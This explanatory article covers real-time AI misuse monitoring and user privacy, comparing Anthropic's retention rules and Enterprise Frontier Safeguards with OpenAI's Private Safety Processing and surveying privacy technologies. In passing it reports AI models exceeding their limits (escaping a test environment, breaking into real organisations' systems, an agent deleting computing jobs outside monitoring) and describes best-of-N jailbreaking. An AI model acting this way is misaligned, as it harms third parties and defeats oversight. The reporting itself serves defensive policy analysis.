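# Monitoring AI Risk in Real Time While Keeping User Data Private

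## Who monitors AI in use, and the privacy tools they can draw on

Monitoring AI in use means examining what people ask a deployed AI system to do, what it produces and what actions it takes for them, to notice harm early. The harm may come from misuse or from the system malfunctioning. Most of the evidence is in conversations and activity records, which often contain medical details, legal advice, trade secrets or information about people who never dealt with an AI company. Privacy-preserving monitoring tries to find signs of harm in those records while letting few people, or none, read them. It borrows from computer security, cryptography and data-protection law. Since June 2026, AI companies and some of their largest customers have openly disagreed about it.

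Suppose a bank's staff use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models on the market, to summarise client records and write software. The bank's programs access the model with credentials, which work like a password. An outsider steals a set and starts sending requests from the bank's account. The outsider first asks what an error message from a login server means. The next night they ask for a script that lists the machines on a network, and later for help tidying code that copies files to an outside address. Any one of these requests could have come from the bank's own engineers, but together they look like preparation for a cyberattack. To see the pattern, someone must compare the requests with one another and with the account's normal traffic, which is full of client records the bank has promised to keep confidential.

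In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists stolen enterprise credentials among the misuse it had seen in the preceding months. The company argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it cannot catch the most sophisticated misuse, which spreads over many sessions and accounts. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's threat reporting. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, one AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks through software) delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

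Anthropic had a stake in this conclusion, since it was defending a decision to keep customers' data for 30 days. Its rival OpenAI had the opposite commercial interest and reached the same conclusion. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI describes attackers who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and accepts that some serious risks show only across several interactions. Axios contrasted the two companies' policies in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Both companies agree on the need for cross-session detection, which finds harm that shows only when several conversations or accounts are examined together. In August they disagreed over whether the provider has to hold readable data to do it.

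### Who is watching, and for what

The provider, the company that runs the model and serves it to others, sees the most by default. OpenAI's developer documentation says its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days unless the law or a threat of harm requires longer. Business customers with stricter duties can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after answering a request.

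Anthropic withdrew that option for its strongest models on June 9, 2026, and has since restored it for some eligible organisations. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. No employee can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for instance after an automated system has flagged it, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. The rule is aimed partly at best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. This attack is easier to recognise from hundreds of variants sent in an afternoon than from a single one, which may look like an oddly worded question.

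Providers can keep some data even under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and encrypted intermediate results of a model's computation may stay on the local processors for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also reserves the right, with written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. A provider under ZDR can therefore check each request as it is processed and keep the result, but it cannot go back to the text of an earlier request when a later one changes how it should be interpreted.

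Many firms rent their models through a cloud company, which changes who can see their traffic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps flagged traffic to most of the OpenAI models it hosts for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, apart from a temporary exemption for eligible customers, and Amazon staff may read what the classifiers flag. None of this content goes to the model's maker. AWS's *Data retention* adds that some makers require human review by Amazon as a condition of offering their models. Microsoft similarly restricts access to flagged material from the OpenAI models it hosts. Authorised Microsoft employees can look up individual flagged requests with a manager's approval each time, and for deployments in the European Economic Area those employees must be located there. These restrictions protect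 customers, but they can also split the evidence of misuse between companies. If an attacker does half the work through Amazon and half through an account with the model's maker, each company has only a partial record.

The deployer, an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own work or products, knows its own operations better than any outsider. A bank, for example, knows which engineer is on leave, whether anyone authorised a network scan and which agent had permission to move money. A deployer can keep its own logs, but it cannot see the provider's other customers, so it would miss a campaign spread thinly across forty firms. Many regulated firms told Anthropic that their own staff should review flags, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. The newest systems allow this. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards send flags to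 the customer. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

Regulators see almost none of this traffic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that the new governance frameworks from the European Union, China and the G7 concentrate on transparency, model evaluations and incident reporting. A regulator that depends on incident reports learns about harm after the event, from a party with reasons to understate it. An insurer is in much the same position, relying on the policyholder's declarations before a loss and the claim file after it. Both are risk owners, like providers and deployers, because they answer in some way for harm from an AI system. Regulators and insurers mostly need rates, such as how often agents exceed their permissions, in how many firms, and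 whether the number is rising.

Different harms leave different evidence. Misuse shows in the wording of requests and in their pattern over time. Detecting an agent that acts outside its authority requires comparing what it did with what its user allowed. OpenAI gives the example of a system that continues after being told to stop, and Pogorelec mentions agents that exploit software flaws to get into internal databases. A plain failure, such as a wrong dosage or an invented court case, is visible in the output, but only someone who knows the right answer will spot it. Unfair outcomes are harder still to detect, because a single refused loan looks the same whether the model was fair or not. Finding unfairness requires comparing refusals across groups of applicants, using data on age, ethnicity or sex that the deployer may not hold and applicants may not want it to collect.

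A monitor (an automated system that examines an AI's inputs, outputs or internal states for signs of harm) can also attach at different points. Bengio and colleagues list the hardware, the prompts, the model's internal computations, the reasoning that some models write out before answering, and the final output. The choice affects privacy as well as detection, because usage figures from the hardware disclose little about a client, while written-out reasoning may repeat the client's whole file.

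### Three meanings of "real time"

People who ask for real-time monitoring may want any of three things, and the privacy problem differs for each.

Blocking happens before the answer reaches the user. Microsoft's content filters, for example, evaluate prompts and completions while the service generates the text, and the classifier models store neither. Blocking doesn't require stored data, so it works well with zero retention. However, a filter that sees only one request cannot take earlier requests into account. It must also decide immediately, so every false positive (a harmless case that the monitor wrongly flags) interrupts an honest user.

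Alerts arrive later, on a scale of hours, while there is still time to limit the damage. In the bank's case, an alert after the second night would let the security team cancel the stolen credentials before the third. Anthropic's new system analyses a rolling window of traffic for this purpose. Alerts therefore depend on keeping some record of the conversation after it ends, whether the text itself, an encrypted copy or a summary, and most of the dispute of 2026 is about what is kept and who holds it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a figure in its announcement for the delay between a suspicious request and the alert, though the difference between ten minutes and a day matters a lot to a bank.

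Periodic statistics come out weekly or quarterly and describe many users at once. They suit regulators, insurers and anyone checking for unfair outcomes or a slow rise in failures, but they will not stop a theft in progress.

Human review fits only the slower two. Microsoft warns customers who opt out of human review that its abuse detection may become less accurate.

### The privacy tools

Computer scientists have developed privacy-enhancing technologies for using data without exposing it. OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) cautions that they are "not silver bullets" but notes that combining them can offset some of their limits. Six of these technologies come up repeatedly in proposals for monitoring AI.

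A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a black box that conceals everything by default and reveals selected data to selected users. Remote attestation gives a distant customer evidence that the TEE is real and is running the right program. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an inspected program. It sends its data only after both checks pass, encrypted so that nothing outside the TEE can read it. Running an AI model this way is called confidential inference. A provider can also run a monitor inside the same TEE to scan every word and release only its verdict.

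Customer-managed keys are simpler. The provider or a cloud company stores the records in encrypted form, and the customer controls the key and can withdraw it at any time. Someone who copies the disk can't read the records, but neither can a monitor, so some process must be allowed to use the key and can read the records while it runs. OpenAI's promise that its personnel have no copy of the customer's keys applies to people, but the automated reviewer presumably still works on readable text, and keeping that text from leaking depends on the reviewer's design.

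Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. For example, five banks might want to know how many of them saw traffic from a suspicious address last week. Each bank splits its answer, one for yes or zero for no, into random-looking pieces, keeps one piece and gives one to each of the other banks. This is called secret sharing. Each bank then adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum. Combining the sums gives the total, say three, and no single bank can tell which of the others answered yes. The basic procedure doesn't stop a bank from lying about its own answer.

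Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. The customer encrypts a prompt, the provider's server computes on the encrypted data, and the customer decrypts the result with their own key. The provider cannot read the prompt or the result, but the computation is far slower. If a monitor flags something as possibly harmful, that flag is encrypted too, so only the customer can read it. The provider therefore relies on the customer to raise the alarm, which a bank would do if a thief were using its account, but a customer who is the attacker would not.

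A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that an approved monitor examined a certain conversation and raised no flag. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the monitor's code without disclosing it. It then runs the monitor and computes a proof that the verdict came from that code and that conversation. A regulator can check the proof with much less effort than repeating the run. This addresses a concern Allen and colleagues describe, that an organisation may claim to run one program while running another. They also note that people in cryptocurrency often use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are short but hide nothing. A valid proof also does not show whether the provider submitted all of its conversations.

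Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what is published. For example, an analyst might count 1,204 users who asked a chatbot about overdoses in March, add a random number and publish 1,198. This noise is large enough that the published figure would have been almost as likely if any one user's data had been left out. The privacy budget, or epsilon, sets how close the two likelihoods must be. A smaller value means more noise and more privacy, and each further release from the same records uses up some of the budget. Because the method hides each individual's effect on the result, it cannot identify a single thief.

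The tools differ most in whom they shut out and in what they leave people to trust.

| Tool | What it hides | From whom | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with remote attestation | Data and code in use | The machine's owner and its other software | The chip maker, the inspected code, hardware without leaks |
| Customer-managed keys | Stored records | Anyone without use of the key | The key service and every process allowed to decrypt |
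| MPC | Each party's input | The other parties | That too few parties collude to rebuild the inputs |
| Homomorphic encryption | Input and result | The computer doing the calculation | The key holder, and the server to run the right calculation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The data behind a statement | Whoever checks the proof | The proof system, and the choice of what to prove |
| Differential privacy | One person's contribution | Readers of the published figures | Usually, whoever holds the raw records and adds the noise |

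### Hiding the input and limiting the output

Differential privacy is the only tool in that table that limits how much the agreed result can reveal about the records behind it. The others control who can see the records or the computation. Specialists call protection of the records "input privacy" and protection of people against what the result discloses "output privacy". A scheme can have either without the other, and much of the argument over AI monitoring comes from people defending one while their opponents are asking about the other.

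A monitor can reveal confidential information even if it runs in a flawless TEE and no human reads the conversations. If it reports suspected high-severity insider dealing on a law firm's account, the provider learns something the firm's client would very much want kept secret, even though input privacy has held completely. Making the message smaller helps only up to a point. With sixteen categories and four levels of severity, there are 64 possible messages, so each carries at most six bits of information, besides the account and the time. But if the monitor's rule is "flag any conversation that mentions this takeover", a single bit reveals whether the firm discussed it. What a short message reveals therefore depends on the rule that triggered it, and on who may write and change the rules.

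A model's outputs can also leak private information in less obvious ways. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025) surveys attacks on machine-learning models, some of which require only the ability to send queries and read responses. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, attribute inference recovers a person's characteristics, and model inversion tries to rebuild the training examples. A monitor trained on one customer's flagged conversations could in principle reveal information about those conversations through its later verdicts on other people's text. This is one reason it matters that, according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use the conversations its system stores to train models or classifiers.

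A company might also do the reverse, publishing only noisy, differentially private counts while its analysts read whatever they like. This protects users against journalists and competitors, but not against the company's own staff.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems both offer input privacy against the provider's employees. To protect output privacy, they limit what each message contains. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, and OpenAI receives a category and a severity. Neither company's announcement gives a mathematical limit on what a long series of these messages could reveal about a customer.

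### Three tests and six positions

Any proposal for monitoring AI has to pass tests of detection, privacy and participation. The detection test measures how much harm the monitor misses, and how many harmless users it flags, when it is allowed to see or remember less. The privacy test is whether user data stays private when someone attacks the hardware, abuses the rules or analyzes the outputs to recover it. Participation is the least technical test but may be the deciding one, because a monitor protects nobody if banks, hospitals and law firms refuse to send their work through it.

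There are six competing positions on whether and how to monitor conversations with AI. Supporters of limited retention would keep conversations for a fixed period, 30 days in Anthropic's June 2026 policy, so that machines and a few authorised people can search them. Others would have an automated reviewer read everything and release only a limited safety signal, such as a category and a severity. A more cautious group would publish only patterns aggregated across many users. Some researchers want to let outsiders, including regulators, run computations on records they cannot see. Another group would examine content as little as possible and instead require proof of which model and which monitor ran. The last group rejects all scanning because it believes a private conversation with an AI deserves protection from machine readers as well as human ones.

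## The case for keeping conversations for a limited time

Anthropic is the main defender of keeping readable conversations for a fixed period. Its argument starts from attacks like the one on the bank, where no single request reveals the theft. Scoring each request as it arrives and then deleting the text works when the classifier is already set up to detect the relevant signs. But the detail that links an attack's requests may emerge a week later, when a victim reports the address of the server that received its files, or when an engineer discovers a new jailbreak. If the provider still has the text, it can search the past month of conversations for that address or jailbreak. Old scores won't help, because the classifier wasn't set up to detect either.

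Anthropic's stated purposes for the rule fit this reasoning. In June, the company said the rule was meant to catch novel attacks, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests, and to reduce false positives, according to the research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

Customers can also be victims. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes attackers who take over a customer's account or key and use it against that customer's own systems, staff or clients. A post on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic has seen such attacks in live traffic and found several only by comparing requests made at different times. The post describes this as the better-grounded part of the case and compares it to ordinary corporate security, where teams keep activity logs because alarms on single events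 miss campaigns. The comparison holds for the method but is weaker on custody, since a firm can hold its own security logs, whereas under Anthropic's rule the supplier holds them.

In a passage of the risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and would put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". A company that expects to lose customers over a policy probably believes in it, but its belief doesn't show how many attacks the policy stops.

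### The rule since June 9, 2026

On every platform that offers a Covered Model, Anthropic or the cloud company keeps the model's prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the first, on June 9, 2026. Anthropic added the 5.1 versions on August 31 and the 5.2 versions on November 9. In each version, Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

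This changed nothing for most users. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, and under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) it keeps them for five years if the user agrees to their use in improving its models. It also already stored the conversations of business customers on standard terms. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, whether they bought it from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester warned these customers that using the new models would void their negotiated zero-retention terms for that traffic, and that they could not opt out.

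Customers had some control over which conversations were kept. Older Claude models stayed under the old terms, and a firm that bought directly from Anthropic could turn on retention for one workspace without turning it on for the others. A law firm could therefore have used Fable 5 on the code for its public website and kept client files on an older model, but its most sensitive work would then have been done with the weaker model.

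Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. That wording allows it to use conversations to improve the safety classifiers, which is presumably how the data would help reduce false positives.

Along with keeping conversations for a limited time, the provider limits staff access to them and records that access in a tamper-proof log. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access to their data. The audit logs matter because a record of who opened a conversation protects the customer only if someone outside the reviewing team reads it.

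Anthropic has loosened the wording of these promises since June. The original version of its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to open a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. It also promised that reviewers' tools would prevent copying, export and download. The current version gives a flag as one example of when review may happen, and no longer includes the sentence about copying. The exception to automatic deletion, which in June covered data that was part of a safety investigation, now covers anything the automated systems have flagged. Opening an investigation presumably takes a human decision and an automated flag doesn't, so the new exception could cover many more conversations. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but customers can hold the company only to the text.

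### What human reviewers add

Anthropic argues that human reviewers remain useful even as automated review improves, because they can tell real misuse from false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are malicious, and that a monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations. That produces about 1,000 false flags, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. A provider that suspended accounts based on these flags alone would mostly suspend honest customers.

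When a filter that acts immediately makes a mistake, it does far less harm than wrongly suspending a hospital's account or reporting a customer to the police. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. When they trigger, the user gets an answer from a less capable model. A reviewer can only avoid the more harmful mistakes by reading the conversation, which can show, for example, whether a flag for credential theft came from a thief or from someone teaching a security course.

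Reviewers can also reconstruct a campaign after discovering part of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a company, stole its AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Investigators also traced a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and makers of drone components. They found that the operators had set AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild it until none did, which a category and a severity score could not have shown.

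These cases support keeping conversations in general better than they support the June rule. All the cyber operations used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. Only one case in the whole report involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it concerned illicit copying of a model's abilities. The new models' extra safeguards may have kept attackers away, or the models may have been too new to attract many. Stored conversations can show investigators how an attack happened, but a review that starts the next morning can come too late to stop it. One of the ShinyHunters intrusions went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

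Anthropic has also used stored records to investigate its own mistakes. From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting left the biological-weapons classifiers off for outside contractors who rate Claude's answers. This affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, according to ai.rud.is. The setting also turned off the logging of flags, so there was no list of suspicious exchanges, but Anthropic still had transcripts and could run a new classifier over them. Excluding authorised safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 exchanges, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

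A second search began in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody had been looking for such break-ins when Anthropic ran its own security tests, but *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company went back through the transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The review covered 141,006 test runs, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress.

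Without a record of an incident, a company may be unable to confirm why it happened. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from the risk report in which AI agents working for an Anthropic employee ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no log that could confirm this.

None of these three examples involved customers' conversations. In the contractor case, the classifiers were off for eleven months, so if Anthropic had deleted everything after 30 days, it could have checked only the last month. The ShinyHunters affiliates had a stolen key for three weeks, which would fit within the 30 days, but an attacker who knows the limit can spread the work over several months. The argument for keeping data for 30 days also supports keeping it longer, which is one reason customers worry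 that the period will grow.

Storing conversations also achieves little if nobody examines them. Anthropic samples its internal traffic at rates that vary by type of traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. After a second stage filters out false positives, human researchers receive about 50 cases a week from this internal monitoring.

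### Theft and court orders

A store of readable conversations is worth stealing. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet, with users' chat histories among more than a million log entries. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a collection platform to get a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They reached no customer data, but Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip. It then cut off the access within 90 minutes.

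Anthropic replies that it limits both the amount of data and the number of people who can reach it. The time limit does reduce the damage, because a thief who copies the whole store once gets at most 30 days of ordinary traffic rather than years of it. Under zero retention, though, the same thief would get only what passed through during the break-in. Customer-managed keys do little against an intruder who takes over a process that is allowed to decrypt. Anthropic also says that its protections for its models are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the best-equipped state hackers, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. Since the models are the company's most valuable property, it would be surprising if customers' conversations were safer.

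Courts and governments can obtain stored data without breaking in. Anthropic says in its transparency reporting that requests from governments and law enforcement may cover the content of conversations. Forrester also connects the 30-day period with a White House order on sharing frontier models with the government before release, which it thinks brings safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility". The link is weak, because that order concerns access to models, and the matching number of days is not evidence of access to users' conversations. An ordinary court order is more likely to expose those conversations.

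A court order can override a company's promise to delete data, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times had sued the company for using its articles to train models, and publishers in the case argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence of copying. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. It now had to keep them for users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for developers without a zero-retention agreement, almost none of whom had anything to do with the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the company's objection in June.

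OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI kept the logs it had already set aside, and the duty continued for certain accounts the publishers had identified. That November, Wang separately ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

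The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. The best argument against a fixed retention period is that a judge can suspend a provider's promise to delete data after 30 days, even in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the user. Anthropic's policy makes an exception for data that the law requires it to keep.

Defenders of retention can answer that such orders are rare, that this one lasted less than five months, and that a litigant can also demand records from the customer. A bank that keeps its own logs may have to produce them, but it would receive the demand itself and could contest it. When the provider holds the logs, the bank depends on the provider to object, as OpenAI did unsuccessfully in this case.

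Flagged data can be kept beyond the 30 days even without a court order. Anthropic's policy for Covered Models gives no end date for keeping it. For Claude's app in the workplace messaging service Slack, Anthropic's *Data retention policy* allows flagged prompts and responses to be kept for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Investigators have good reason to want long-term records of suspicious accounts. But a customer whose harmless conversation triggered the flag bears the same risk of exposure for as long as the copy exists.

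### Firms that cannot hand the data over

Some customers' own rules restrict who may hold or read the material, however good Anthropic's security is. Even when a firm is allowed to share it, doing so takes work. Customers told Anthropic that adding another company to those trusted with their data means notifying all their own clients, changing contracts and meeting internal requirements for storage and audit.

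Retaining conversations doesn't have to mean sending data to a new company. When a firm uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained conversations stay with Amazon or Google, which may already hold the firm's other records. This reduces the paperwork, but it does little for a lawyer who may not show privileged documents to outsiders if Amazon employees, instead of Anthropic's, can open flagged conversations.

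On September 1, 2026, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic largely gave way on this point. It offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the new models, which it could withdraw and which covered only their own internal business applications. It also announced a permanent replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which has been in public beta since November. Anthropic maintained its argument for comparing conversations over time. The new system still stores conversations for a rolling window, but the customer can hold them.

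## The case for automated review that releases only a short signal

Moving stored conversations into the customer's own cloud changes who holds them, but a person or a program must still read them to find an attack. OpenAI's position is that a program can read what a customer sends without OpenAI's staff reading it, and that only a category and a severity, such as "credential theft, high", should leave the protected space. OpenAI built Private Safety Processing on this principle, and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards now offer something close to it.

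The position depends on treating a machine reader differently from a human one. A bank that would never let a supplier's employees open its client files already lets software scan those files for viruses. On this view, the danger is that people learn something they can repeat or that copies leak, and a program that reads a file and reports one of a few fixed labels adds little to either risk. Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default, and that they give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a written policy alone.

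Security teams already do much of their work without reading content. They have relied on derived indicators for a generation, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia sees Anthropic and OpenAI as arguing over how much raw content a provider needs besides the signals it keeps. In August, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the case to stay with the customer and the provider to hold only the alert.

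That distinction separates three jobs that a provider used to do together. Custody means holding the records, detection means running the program that looks for harm, and investigation means reading a flagged conversation to find out what happened. Both new systems leave detection with the provider and let the customer take over custody and investigation. Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer at Wells Fargo, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the bank keeps its logs under its own keys and Anthropic runs detection.

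### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed the system on August 19, 2026. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, OpenAI began a phased release on September 22 to customers of its API, the interface through which a firm's own software calls a model. Only approved API and enterprise customers can use the system. Consumer ChatGPT plans never had zero data retention, and their terms have not changed.

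OpenAI first runs each request through the classifiers it already used for its zero-retention customers. If no classifier refers the interaction for review and no sampling rule selects it, OpenAI keeps no text. Otherwise, according to Convective's description of OpenAI's implementation guide, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set storage rules that delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

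If the customer has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record. The automated reviewer also needs the customer's key, so the customer can presumably stop the review by withdrawing it.

When the reviewer finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to enforce its rules against the account. OpenAI staff cannot open the conversation, however severe the flag. A customer that thinks the flag is wrong looks up the conversation in its own systems and decides how much to show OpenAI. A customer that has confirmed abuse can also choose to share material to help investigate it. In its announcement, OpenAI set no deadline for deciding appeals and did not say whether an account stays open during one. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved problems of such designs.

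The existing exception for suspected child sexual abuse images still applies. A person examines each image that OpenAI's scanner flags, and no privacy setting turns this review off, because US law requires providers to report apparent abuse material. If a children's hospital sends clinical photographs to the model, the scanner could flag one by mistake and an OpenAI employee would then see it.

Convective notes that few compliance teams would expect this arrangement when they read "zero retention". The term describes what OpenAI keeps, but the customer may now hold up to 30 days of encrypted conversations. The customer's access rules and deletion policy have to cover them.

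OpenAI also has two other arrangements, which it can impose on a customer by written notice. Under one of them, Private Retention, it keeps the encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". In August, OpenAI said that customers control the encryption keys for provider-held storage. In its developer documentation, it promises to encrypt Private Retention logs, but its description of the arrangement does not specify who holds the keys. The exception for legal requirements would mean little if OpenAI could not read the logs. Private Retention also covers fewer services than zero data retention; it does not cover image generation or live voice.

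Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for severe risks, lets OpenAI's staff read content that its classifiers flag. A customer who chooses Private Safety Processing so that no person reads its content should therefore check under what conditions OpenAI could move that customer to Safety Retention.

### Single requests or patterns

OpenAI's main promise in August was that the new system would find patterns across related interactions, which its older zero-retention checks could not do. It is unclear whether the version released in September does so. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's September 22 white paper, *Private Safety Processing Overview*, and describes a system that reviews individual prompts and responses and may release a limited signal after each review. Convective's account of the implementation guide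 also starts from a single interaction and includes no step that compares several.

The storage suggests that OpenAI at least intends to compare interactions across sessions. A program that judges one interaction at a time could finish within seconds and would not need 30-day records or an index for retrieving them. But customers can also consult the records when they investigate an alert. OpenAI has demonstrably delivered review of single interactions and the kind of store that cross-session detection would need.

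Even a working comparison could use only what is in that store. In the example of the bank with stolen credentials, the thief's first request was an innocent-looking question about an error message. No classifier would have had much reason to refer it, so the system would have kept it only if the sampling rule picked it. Suppose a more patient thief sends 20 requests that all look harmless, and OpenAI samples one interaction in a hundred, a rate chosen only for illustration. The chance that the store holds at least two of the 20, the minimum needed for a comparison, is about 1.7%.

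OpenAI could lower the classifier's threshold to store more, but it would then keep more harmless work. The design works better against someone who repeatedly probes the model's safeguards, because they would keep triggering the classifier and the store would hold most of the evidence. So the system, as described, is better at connecting requests that already look suspicious than at discovering that a series of ordinary requests forms an attack.

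### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

Anthropic's system entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Anthropic's September sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, asks organisations to fill in a form so that the company can confirm their eligibility, and warns that completing it does not guarantee access.

The system has three controls that a customer can turn on separately. Customer-owned storage puts the activity data that Anthropic monitors in the customer's own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Customer-managed keys let the customer control the encryption. With fully automated review, Anthropic's employees don't need to examine what the monitor finds.

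Anthropic's monitor analyses a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone is using stolen or leaked credentials. Flags go directly to the customer's staff, as many regulated firms had requested.

Anthropic's description of the monitor begins with traffic over time, while accounts of OpenAI's system begin with a single interaction. Stripe, a payments company that plans to use the safeguards, says they keep conversation logs in its Amazon account. If those logs include unflagged conversations, as Stripe's description suggests, the monitor could connect the thief's first harmless question with the later requests. It could also search the logs again after Anthropic learned of a new jailbreak, which was one of the main arguments for keeping conversations.

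Anthropic did not specify in its announcement the length of the window, which determines how far back the monitor can look. The technology news site The Stack reported that customers must still store the data but can do so under their own retention policies. Unless Anthropic sets a minimum retention period, a bank that normally deletes such logs after two days would leave the monitor little to compare.

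If a firm doesn't opt for fully automated review, Anthropic's reviewers can presumably still open its flagged conversations, as under the June rule. Some firms may prefer this. A company of 40 people, for example, may have nobody who can tell a real intrusion from an engineer's late-night experiment, and it may trust Anthropic's investigators more than its own judgement.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and read the data and to move it out of the cloud account ("egress"). The egress fees suggest that at least some of the logs go to Anthropic's systems for analysis. One customer quoted by Anthropic says the logs stay in the customer's cloud unless the customer wants them moved. Both can be true if turning on monitoring counts as agreeing to the transfer, but a legal team that hears "the data stays in our cloud" has reason to ask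 where the monitor runs.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Customer's cloud account, or OpenAI's servers under Private Retention | Customer's cloud account, if the customer opts in |
| What goes into storage | Flagged and sampled interactions, for 30 days in the customer's account | Activity data for a rolling window of unannounced length |
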